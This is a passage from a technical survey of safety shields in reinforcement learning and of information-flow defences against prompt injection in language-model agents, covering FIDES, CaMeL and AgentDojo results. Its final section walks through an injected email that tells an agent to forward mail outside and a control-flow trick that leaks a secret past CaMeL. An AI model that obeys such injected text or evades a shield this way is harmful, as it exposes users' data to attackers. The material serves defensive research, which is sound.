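Here κ is the margin between the baseline's cost and the limit, and Δ is the margin the safest possible policy would leave. With ε at 0.01 and κ at 0.1, the bracketed sum is 10,000 + 100, so the baseline's small margin adds only 1 per cent.

Huang and colleagues treat the factor 1/Δ² as a constant, which is reasonable when Δ is 0.5 and the factor is 4. But if even the safest policy stays only 0.1 below the limit, the agent may need 100 times as many episodes. For environments with too many states to list, where a small set of features describes the transitions, their method also multiplies the main term by 1/κ². The "nearly no" in the title therefore holds only when the safest policy stays well below the limit.

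The two results agree that the baseline's margin adds a one-off term that grows with its inverse square. The remaining difference comes from their assumptions:

- Huang and colleagues limit the expected cost of an episode. An agent can meet such a limit by running a risky policy in only some episodes, like the dock robot that took route A on half its runs. The bandit agent has to keep every single choice within the limit.
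- Sample complexity counts episodes, not lost reward. An agent that explores cautiously for 10,000 episodes may give up a great deal of reward, and only regret would include it.
- Each episode starts again from the same state. A rover in a crater gets no second episode.
- The reward-free agent knows what each action costs in each state and has to learn only where its actions lead. The bandit agent has to learn the costs as well.

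The first difference probably matters most. Pacchiano and colleagues also study a relaxed version of their problem, in which the agent may choose at random and only the average cost of its choice must stay within the limit. The agent can then explore safely even when the actions are unrelated, because it can try an unknown one with a small probability. A doctor using this approach would give a few patients a treatment whose side effects might be far above the limit.

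### Strict limits and slightly relaxed ones

Agents in a changing environment can also have low regret under a limit that holds in every episode. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, prove this for environments in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a set of known features. With high probability, their agent meets the limit on expected cost in every episode. Its regret after K episodes grows as

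√K/ξ,

where ξ is the baseline's margin. There is also a one-off term proportional to 1/ξ², and both terms grow with the number of features and the length of the episodes.

At first the agent knows so little that a pessimistic check may reject every policy, even the baseline. Kitamura and colleagues therefore have the agent run the baseline whenever its uncertainty about the baseline's cost exceeds half the margin ξ. They prove that the number of these episodes grows only with the logarithm of K, the total number of episodes, but also with 1/ξ². With a margin of 0.02, the agent may need 25 times as many as with a margin of 0.1.

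Allowing small violations of the limit lowers the regret bound. Kitamura and colleagues compare their result with an earlier algorithm that works in the same kind of environment but may exceed the limit, as long as its total excess over K episodes grows no faster than √K. After 10,000 episodes, that is an average excess of about 0.01 per episode, ignoring constants, and the average keeps falling. This algorithm's regret also grows as √K, but without the factor 1/ξ. Guaranteeing no violations therefore makes the regret bound 10 times larger at a margin ξ of 0.1 and 50 times larger at 0.02, not counting other differences between the algorithms.

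This difference is in what researchers have proved about the two sets of algorithms, and a better safe algorithm might remove it. Every safe method that Kitamura and colleagues list has the factor 1/ξ, and they leave open whether that factor is necessary. The relaxed algorithm's computing time grows as K^H, where H is the length of an episode, so it is impractical for all but the shortest tasks. The strict algorithm needs far less computation, and the amount does not depend on the number of states.

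### Shields built from samples

The bounds describe worst cases. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested shields built from data instead of a known model.

The first, published in June by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, separates data collection from learning. It runs every action in every state in a simulator, up to 20,000 times each, and uses the results to compute an interval for each transition probability, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. The shield assumes the worst values within these intervals and gives the agent a risk budget, as in the method for known probabilities.

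Even in a simple case, this takes a lot of data. If the dock robot brakes 10 times without sliding, the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval for the probability of a slide is still 31 per cent. After 100 trials without a slide, the limit is 3.6 per cent, and after 10,000 it is 0.04 per cent. A real task has many transitions, and the intervals for all of them have to be right together. If 1,000 transitions share the permitted 5 per cent error, the upper limit after 100 trials without a slide rises from 3.6 to 10 per cent.

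Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of three tasks: media streaming, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs. In one version of the grid, an agent that touches a bomb has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step. They compared the robust shield with one that was given the true probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as if they were exact.

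With few samples, the robust shield kept violations well below the permitted level, but the agents earned less than they did with known probabilities. As the samples increased, the intervals narrowed and the return rose close to that with the known model. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the smallest datasets were not enough to build a robust shield, because the worst case always exceeded the permitted risk. Agents using the shield based on observed frequencies often earned a high return from the start, but with small and moderate samples they frequently exceeded the permitted risk.

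The experiment is a weak check on the strictest safety limits. With three training runs and 15 episodes per evaluation, it could not distinguish a 1 per cent violation rate from a 3 per cent one, so the guarantee rests on the proof. The results also leave out the time and risk of collecting data on a real dock. The bomb grid has 225 cells and 5 actions, so trying each action 20,000 times in each cell would take about 22 million steps, with no shield to protect the robot. The method therefore needs a simulator or a large store of old data.

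### Shields that improve as the agent learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August, does not use the simulator. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and it collects data while it learns the task. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield. By default, the shield looks 100 steps ahead and is designed to keep the risk over those steps below 5 per cent. The default estimates are intervals with no statistical guarantee. An alternative has a guarantee, but it needs more data, and in some cases its estimates never became precise enough to be useful.

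The experimenters ran each configuration 100 times on five tasks. In the first, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft, and in the second, an ant has to get around a predator. In the third, the agent crosses terrain with sinkholes, and in the fourth, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In the fifth, a spacecraft earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and later checkpoints are riskier to reach.

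During the first 1,000 episodes, the shield had no data, so every action looked unsafe and it allowed only those closest to the safest one. The first update changed the shield so much that the agent was in effect facing a new environment. In three tasks, the agent's return dropped, then recovered as it adapted. In most tasks, the agent committed about as many violations during training as it did with a shield given the true probabilities.

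In the two-road task, the shielded agent learned to take the safe road. It earned 5.12 with no violations, while the unshielded agent earned 9.57 and had a violation in 40.1 per cent of episodes. The gravity task shows more clearly how not knowing the model reduces return. After training, the unshielded agent earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, although it had been penalized for crashes during training. With a shield that knew the probabilities, the return was 19.86 and the crash rate 4.5 per cent. With the learned shield, the return was 8.27 and the crash rate 3.9 per cent. Avoiding crashes with a known model therefore reduced the return by about 10.5, and having to learn the model reduced it by a further 11.6.

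The experimenters also varied how far ahead the learned shield looked. The last column of the table shows the return lost per crash avoided, compared with the previous row.

| Shield in the gravity task | Return | Episodes with a crash | Return lost per extra crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% | |
| 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% | 11 |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% | 10 |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% | 34 |
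| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 121 |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 281 |

Avoiding the first crashes reduced return only slightly, but avoiding the last ones reduced it a lot. An operator who loses 50 units of return in each crash should choose a shield that looks about 50 steps ahead, while one who loses 1,000 should choose the strictest shield. Knowing the probabilities would help either operator. The shield with the true model gave about the same return as the learned 50-step shield, with a third of the crashes.

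The agent could learn this much only because, on 5 per cent of steps, it chose at random from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. When the experimenters restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. It then missed better routes in the predator and gravity tasks. The unshielded steps raised the return, but because of them the method cannot guarantee safety during training.

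A cautious shield can make the final policy less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent soon found a mediocre route and gathered most of its data there. The intervals around the estimates narrowed for that route but stayed wide for others, so the shield rated the familiar route as safer and kept the agent on it. Frequent updates seem to have made this worse. With a new shield every 250 episodes, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent when the shield changed every 2,000.

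## How does the cost change as environments become more complex?

As an environment gains variables, agents or hidden information, a shield's checker can need more computing time and memory to certify actions. If it needs more than is available, the designer has to use a coarser check, which rejects more safe actions and may lower the return. Researchers often measure the growth in computing time, but seldom the return lost to a coarser check.

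### How the work of certification grows

A checker that goes through every state, like the backward search described earlier, has more work to do when a system has more variables. If each variable can take 100 values, four variables give 100 million states and six give a trillion. The dock robot needs only two variables, distance and speed, but a drone flying in a vertical plane needs six.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues, in its 2023 version, compares how the main methods scale.

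| Method | How the work grows | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Automata built from logical formulas | Exponentially, when building the shield | Small, discrete state spaces |
| Exact reachability | Exponentially with the number of state variables | Infeasible above about four variables |
| Set-based reachability | Polynomially, for most set shapes | Sets must have particular shapes |
| Barrier functions | Little work per step, but finding the function can take exponential work | Hard to find, especially with moving obstacles |

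An automaton tracks whether a rule such as "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds" still holds. Exact reachability computes the set of states that can lead to an unavoidable violation, whatever shape that set has. Set-based reachability takes less computation because it encloses every state the system might reach in a simple shape. That shape also includes states the system can't reach, which makes the checker more conservative, so it can reject actions that are safe.

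Krasowski and colleagues computed the safe set for their drone with an algorithm that also works in higher dimensions. But their shields needed the set as a list of its flat faces, and converting it to that form takes too much computation for larger systems.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives more recent timings for shields that search through discrete states. It uses the maze of traps described earlier, in which a robot cannot observe its exact position.

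| Grid | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 second |
| 8 × 8 | 65 | 18 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 10 minutes |
| 16 × 16 | 257 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | Not finished after 28 hours |

The number of states grew sevenfold between the first grid and the fourth, while the computation time grew several thousandfold. The shield has to account for every set of positions the robot might be in, and the number of these sets can double with each extra state.

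The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. In a task where the agent must evade a faster robot, the same method handled 10,368 states in 25 minutes but failed at 16,391. The Pac-Man shield with a risk budget, which had access to the full state, had a safety model of more than 100,000 states.

### Why lost return need not keep pace

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm by setting the power of the motor in each joint between 0 and 100. All settings are safe, but a crude checker rejects any action that sets a motor below 5 or above 95. Each joint multiplies the share of possible actions that the checker certifies by 0.9, so it certifies 90 per cent with one joint, 53 per cent with six and 12 per cent with twenty.

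The loss in return depends on what the arm has to do. The last three columns of the table show this loss for three versions of the task.

| Joints | Actions certified | Errors add up | Full power is best | Every joint must be exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.25% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 | 53% | 0.25% | 5% | 47% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.25% | 5% | 88% |

In the first version, the best power for each joint is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, and each point of error loses 1 per cent of that joint's contribution. A joint's best setting is uncertified one time in ten, and the nearest certified setting is then 2.5 points away on average, so the arm loses 0.25 per cent of its return however many joints it has. If full power is always best, the arm loses 5 per cent, even with a single joint and 90 per cent of its actions certified. The return falls in proportion to the certified share only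 in the last version, where the return is zero unless every joint can be set to exactly its best power.

A checker that can allow only regions of certain shapes may exclude a much larger share of the safe actions as the action space gains dimensions. The largest square that fits inside a circle covers 64 per cent of it, but the largest cube inside a six-dimensional ball covers only 6 per cent. This lowers performance only if the good actions lie in the part left out.

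Permissiveness does not always fall as a task grows. In the larger of the two drone-delivery tasks described earlier, the classical shield allowed a slightly larger share of a random agent's actions than in the smaller one.

### Checking only where it is needed

A shield can reduce computation by checking only the states the agent could soon reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that runs while the agent is moving and checks only the next decision and a limited number of steps after it.

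The experimenters tested the shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first without running into itself or its opponent. A snake can choose its direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each direction the snake could take at the next crossing.

Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, even in the worst case. At 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the worst case was about three seconds. The time grew exponentially from there, to an average of more than ten seconds for look-aheads close to 30 steps. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 hardly changed the time, although it greatly increased the number of positions they could be in. By comparison, computing a shield in advance for a similar game took about six hours, with a look-ahead of only 10 steps.

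The amount of computation therefore depends much less on the size of the whole environment, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the look-ahead. Each additional opponent also multiplies the number of states to check.

The shield did not lower the return in Snake. With a simple learning algorithm, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded agent won 54. In another experiment, adding a shield with a risk threshold of 0.01 to an agent trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913 in 1,000 games and its average reward from 78 to 96.

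A third agent, which got most of its reward from eating apples, did earn slightly less during training with a strict threshold of 0.01 than with one of 0.5. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

Online shielding suits agents that have time between decisions. The time a check can take has no upper limit, so the agent needs a safe way to wait. A factory robot whose tasks last minutes has time for a long look-ahead, but a drone that has to correct its course many times a second does not. A short look-ahead also gives a weaker guarantee, because the agent may enter a position from which a violation is likely soon after the look-ahead ends.

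Another way to save work is to find out in advance where the agent needs no shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best from each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but a program that checks neural networks mathematically found situations in which each of them would collide.

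A full shield prevented all collisions in Particle World, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Building the shield took less than three seconds, so almost all the extra time came from calling it on every step. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the agents' actions.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the number of calls as follows:

1. They divided the agent's possible inputs into regions and estimated by sampling which regions were safe.
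2. They used the verification program to prove that the agent acts safely everywhere in those regions. If a proof failed, they reclassified the region as unsafe.
3. They merged the unsafe regions, about 60,000 per agent, into larger blocks, so that the agent could quickly tell whether it was in one.
4. They called the shield only inside those blocks.

The shield then ran on 29 to 45 per cent of steps in Particle World, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as much computing time as without a shield. In the second task, where a robot navigates without a map, computing time fell from 4.4–4.8 times the unshielded level to 1.5–3.6 times. However, the experimenters skipped the proofs in that task to save time, so the shield's guarantee there is only probabilistic.

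This method should not reduce the return more than a full shield does. Wherever the shield is off, a proof shows that the agent's own action is safe, so a shield would not need to change it. If the merged blocks are too large, the agent only makes some unnecessary calls to the shield. The main drawback is the verification time, which was between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster. The proofs apply to one trained network, so engineers would have to repeat them after any further training.

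### Adapting to changing conditions

A fixed shield must always allow for the worst conditions, as the dock robot's shield allows for slides even on dry days. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead estimates the current conditions while the agent is running.

In the simulated tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. Gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia change from episode to episode, and the robot is not given their values. A model infers from recent movements how the robot is responding. The shield then uses the model to predict the results of several candidate actions and gives priority to those that keep a safe margin from any hazard. The margin widens when recent predictions have been inaccurate.

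To save time, the shield first tests whether a hazard is near enough to matter, and does the full check only if it is. The full check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task. The shield and a change to the training that discourages risky behaviour together increased the running time of an episode by 5 to 45 per cent.

The method had lower violation rates than the standard safe-learning algorithms and kept competitive returns. It also did well in tests with more obstacles and with conditions outside the training range, such as much lower friction.

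However, these returns do not come with a hard guarantee. If none of the candidate actions passes the check, the shield executes the one with the best score anyway. Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run violation rate of

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted rate of prediction failures and ε reflects how often the shield has no safe action to choose. They set δ at 2 per cent. If ε were 5 per cent, the limit would be about 7 violations per 100 steps, which is far too many for most uses where a violation means a collision. To rule out violations entirely, the shield would need a margin wide enough for the worst possible prediction error, and it would then lose some of the freedom it gained by adapting.

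### Giving each agent its own shield

Each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Nine cars that each choose among three accelerations have 19,683 combinations at each step. Designers can avoid checking all of them by giving each agent a separate shield, but these shields may block actions that are safe only if the agents coordinate.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose between two actions. These could be two robots that can each go or wait at a doorway wide enough for only one. A central shield would block only one of the four combinations, the one in which both go. Two separate shields must ensure that each robot's action is safe whatever the other does, so neither robot may ever go. If the robots are rewarded only for getting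 through, they receive no reward.

A contract between the robots removes this loss. If the second robot's shield makes it wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot go. Adalat and colleagues certify each contract by checking that all the agents can keep their promises at the same time. A learning algorithm then chooses the certified contract that earns the team the most reward. They prove that this can recover the best safe deterministic policy if one of the available contracts allows it. But the number of possible contracts also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten possible promises per agent, two agents have 100 contracts to choose from and five agents have 100,000.

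Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both the computing time saved and the resulting performance. In their main task, cars drive in a line, and each has to stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. A car cannot stop the one behind from crashing into it, so each car's shield assumes that the car behind will keep its distance, and that car's own shield makes sure that it does.

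With a maximum gap of 200 metres between cars, computing a central shield for three cars was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. A shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the experimenters reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield for three cars took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

The goal is to keep the total of the cars' gaps over 100 seconds as small as possible. The shielded cars reached 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. The best unshielded cars reached 16,854, or about 19 metres, by driving so close together that they risked a crash. Most unshielded cars did much worse, often scoring above 100,000 because of penalties for crashes.

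The shielded cars' total was 57 per cent higher than the best unshielded total, but we can't tell how much of this came from using separate shields. Some of it is the specification cost of keeping a safe distance. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and each shielded car learned to reduce only its own gap. Isolating the certification cost would require running the same cars behind a central shield, which is far too large to compute for ten cars.

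In a second task, ten chemical production units share material and buy more when they need it. The shielded agents spent 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents. A single learner controlling all ten units with the same shields spent 292, so the gain came from training the units one at a time. The shields helped with this because their guarantees limited how the units could affect one another.

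Splitting the shield can also help a single agent. Carr and colleagues divided their grids into quarters and computed a shield for each. This took 27 minutes for the 20 by 20 maze, whereas computing one shield for the whole maze had not finished after 28 hours. They say the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before. The sizes they list show only about a fivefold increase, from 10,368 to 49,235 states, although they could not count the states in their largest task.

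They also compared how well agents learned with each kind of shield.

| Shield | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% |
| One for the whole task | 90% | 95% |
| Several for parts of the task | 75% | 95% |

The split shields slowed learning but did not lower the final success rate. This is fairly direct evidence that a coarser certificate need not reduce the final return. But the comparison includes whole-task shields, so it only covers tasks small enough to have them. In the larger tasks, agents with split shields could only be compared with unshielded agents, which they clearly outperformed.

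### When agents see only part of the scene

Shielding each agent separately is harder when agents see only their own surroundings and cannot communicate. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent a shield that tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has seen and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them.

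They tested a strict shield and a more permissive one in small grids where each agent has to reach a target without colliding with another agent. The table shows how often all the agents reached their targets in a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The agents chose at random from the actions available to them.

| Agents | Distance each can see | No shield | Strict shield | Permissive shield | Permissive shield found no safe action |
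|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cells | 27% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 27% | 6% | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 27% | 5% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3% | 1% | 26% | 41% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 3% | 1% | 53% | 2% |

Neither shield allowed a collision. The strict shield often made agents stay put, so they reached their targets less often than with no shield. With the permissive shield, adding a third agent reduced the success rate from 91 to 26 per cent when agents could see one cell. Much of this drop occurred because the shield could no longer find an action guaranteed to be safe. Letting the agents see one cell further doubled the success rate, so in this case better sensors would help more than a faster checker.

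Shielding explains only part of the drop from 91 to 26 per cent. Three agents in seven cells get in each other's way even without a shield, and the unshielded success rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent. Random agents also make poor use of whatever actions they are allowed. Yang and Yoshida also trained agents, but only pairs on a 3 by 3 grid. Trained agents with the permissive shield reached their targets most often, while those with the strict shield did only slightly better than random agents under the same shield.

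### How to measure lost return against size

None of these experiments provides a formula for how much a shield reduces return as the environment grows. Some vary the environment's size but mainly report computing time. In others, the learning algorithm or the difficulty of the task changes along with the shield.

A suitable experiment would use a task that can grow one step at a time, such as a line of two cars, then three, and so on. Speeds and distances would have to be coarse enough to compute a central shield for the first few sizes. At each size, the experimenters would calculate the best return of any safe policy, J_safe, and the best return under a coarser shield, J_cert. They should calculate both by exact planning, because a trained agent would also lose some return through imperfect learning, and that loss would change with size too.

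Returns at different sizes are not directly comparable, so the loss needs a common scale. One option is

(J_safe − J_cert)/(J_safe − J_idle),

where J_idle is the return of a simple safe policy such as keeping the largest permitted gap. The result is 0 if the coarser shield loses nothing and 1 if the agent might as well follow the simple policy. In the doorway example, where J_idle is the return from always waiting, it is 1 with separate shields and 0 with the right contract.

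The experimenters should keep the computing budget fixed as the task grows, then repeat the test with ten times the budget to see how much of the lost return they recover. They should also vary the number of agents, the number of variables and the range of vision separately. When tasks are too large for exact planning, they could build ones whose best safe policy is known in advance, such as a row of doorways with a known best order for the robots to pass through.

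## What does a provable guarantee cost language-model agents?

A language-model agent works by calling tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, open a web page or transfer money. The result of each call is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or a web page, and the model may follow it as though the user had given it. Training and filtering make these attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences.

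A stricter defence puts a shield between the model and its tools. The shield tracks where each piece of data came from and allows a tool call only if those origins satisfy a policy, rather than judging whether text looks malicious. Most measurements of the resulting performance loss use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks that involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

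### How labels block a call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have written the data and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

Labels spread from data to anything derived from it. A text that draws on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The shield cannot detect which parts of a language model's input affected the output, so it gives the output the combined labels of all the input.

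Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager.

1. The user's request is trusted, so the model starts with a trusted context.
2. The agent reads the emails. Outsiders can write emails, so their text is untrusted, and the context is now untrusted too.
3. One email contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model obeys and proposes the call.
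4. The policy allows the agent to send email only from a trusted context, so the shield blocks the call.

The shield would also block the summary for the manager, even when nobody had attacked, because that call comes from the same untrusted context. The same conservatism delays the dock robot. Some policies make an exception for messages whose recipients are already allowed to read everything in them.

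### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The shield can certify more calls if the model that plans the task never receives the untrusted text. The software developer Simon Willison proposed such a design in 2023. A planning model has access to the tools but receives only a placeholder, such as "email 1", in place of the text. A second, quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. In the example, the planner has the quarantined model summarize the text, receives a placeholder for the summary and sends the summary to the manager by using that placeholder. The planner's context stays trusted, so the shield can allow the call.

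An attacker can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, deals with this. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the latest email. The planner writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. CaMeL runs the program and records that the address came from an untrusted email. It asks the user before sending unless the address is already on a trusted list.

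CaMeL's planner writes its program without seeing any of the data. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can read the contents of a placeholder, but doing so makes the context untrusted. This difference matters for tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "if one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar".

Costa and colleagues classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as having a sequence of calls that the planner can fix in advance, and an ideal planner should complete all of them under the FIDES policies. The other 20 depend on what the agent reads. Sixteen of these are among the 37 banking and Slack tasks, and only four are among the 60 office and travel tasks.

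FIDES offers a partial remedy for such tasks by letting the quarantined model answer a question with only "yes" or "no". A policy may let the planner act on that one bit, since an attacker can do little with it. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their experiments.

### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies secret data into a place an attacker can see. The proof covers only direct flows of data, so indirect leaks remain possible. For example, if the agent sends a public message only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the message learns something about the file.

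A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Dongol argues that this is too strict for a useful agent. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours would violate noninterference, even though the user wants it to disclose them. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same shield but never obeys injected text. The agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. A shield that denies every call passes this test, so Dongol notes that task completion has to be checked separately.

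Tracking is also easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a leak in CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether an account balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if the balance is high, because the decision depends on a secret. But the program can take a detour through two public variables, A and B, which both start as true:

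1. If the balance is high, set A to false.
2. If A is still true, set B to false.
3. If B is still true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the instruction that would change B. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an instruction changes it, so B still counts as public and the email goes out. To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it. A proof checker verified the proof.

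A correct proof does not show that an action is wise. In the summary example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would send to the manager without breaking any rule. The model can also make mistakes without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. In the FIDES experiments, the agent judged a payment suspicious by its size, without opening the description, and changed the password. The shield correctly allowed this because the amounts and dates were trusted data.

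The guarantee also depends on which fields are labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it would probably have to mark more of them as untrusted, and its shield would then block more calls.

### The cost on short tasks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, a loss of one completed task in twelve.

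Costa and colleagues found a larger loss with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without attacks. The last column weights each group by its number of tasks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 82 |
| Labels and policies, no hiding | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
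| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 52 |

Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent halved its completion rate. Hiding the untrusted text recovered about a quarter of the loss. In a separate test, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded against any agent with policies on.

About two-thirds of the 30-point gap between FIDES and the undefended agent remained with the policies off. GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made its context untrusted. These are learning costs in the sense used earlier, since a better planner could have completed more tasks under the same rules. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

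Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to pay a bill. The policy forbids this flow of data even though the user wants it, so this part of the loss comes from how the policy is specified.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policy checks off and on, three times per task. Turning the checks on reduced completion from 66.7 to 37.5 per cent with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8 to 37.5 per cent with MiMo-v2.5. They also cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a shield written in the programming language Haskell, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Banking and Slack have the most tasks that depend on untrusted data, so these losses are probably larger than the average over all of AgentDojo. The banking results also have wide margins of error, more than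 20 percentage points either way, because there are only 16 tasks.

Their own agent, Randori, completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its shield was on. Before reading any untrusted data, Randori can declare that it will accept a particular item, such as the contents of the bill the user wants to pay. It also tests its program in a simulated environment until it works, so errors during testing do not make the real run untrusted.

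Accepting data in advance weakens the guarantee. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both in a task where the agent had to pay whatever a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to accept data in advance, Randori's task completion with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent. That is still well above CaMeL's 37.5 per cent with the same model, but the comparison favours Randori because it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies.

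### Counting approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite drops of up to 30 per cent for shields of this kind but object to how researchers measure them. In most experiments, a task counts as failed when the shield blocks a call, even though the agent could ask the user to approve it. The undefended agent in the same experiment may make any call, as if a user had approved every one.

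They propose reporting the completion rate as a function of k, the number of approvals allowed per task. Suppose a shielded agent attempts ten tasks. It completes six without approval and three with one approval each, and it fails the tenth. Its completion rate is 60 per cent at k = 0 and 90 per cent at k = 1.

Suppose an undefended agent can also complete nine of the ten tasks, and six of those nine involve an action with real consequences, such as a payment. An operator who worries about prompt injection will want to approve each of those actions, so the undefended agent completes only three tasks, or 30 per cent, without approvals. The usual comparison, between 60 per cent for the shielded agent and 90 per cent for the undefended agent, gives a loss of 30 points. When both agents run without approvals (k = 0), the shielded agent is 30 points ahead.

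Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the operator would do without a shield. Some products ask for approval by default. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that reads files freely but asks before most other actions. Other operators would let an undefended agent run unattended, and it would complete 90 per cent of the tasks without approvals. For them, the shield lowers the share of tasks completed without approval by 30 percentage points, a loss to be weighed against the harm from successful attacks. The count also assumes that users consider each request carefully, which becomes less likely as requests multiply.

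### A planner that knows the rules

FIDES does not tell its planner what the policies are, so the planner may break one when another route would have worked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a planner on top of FIDES that can see each tool's policy in the tool's description, as well as the label of its own context. Before it opens a placeholder, Prudentia has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it will make next. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

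The table shows completion rates on AgentDojo, in per cent.

| Model | Undefended, unlimited approvals | Undefended, none | FIDES, none | Prudentia, none | Prudentia, at most one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
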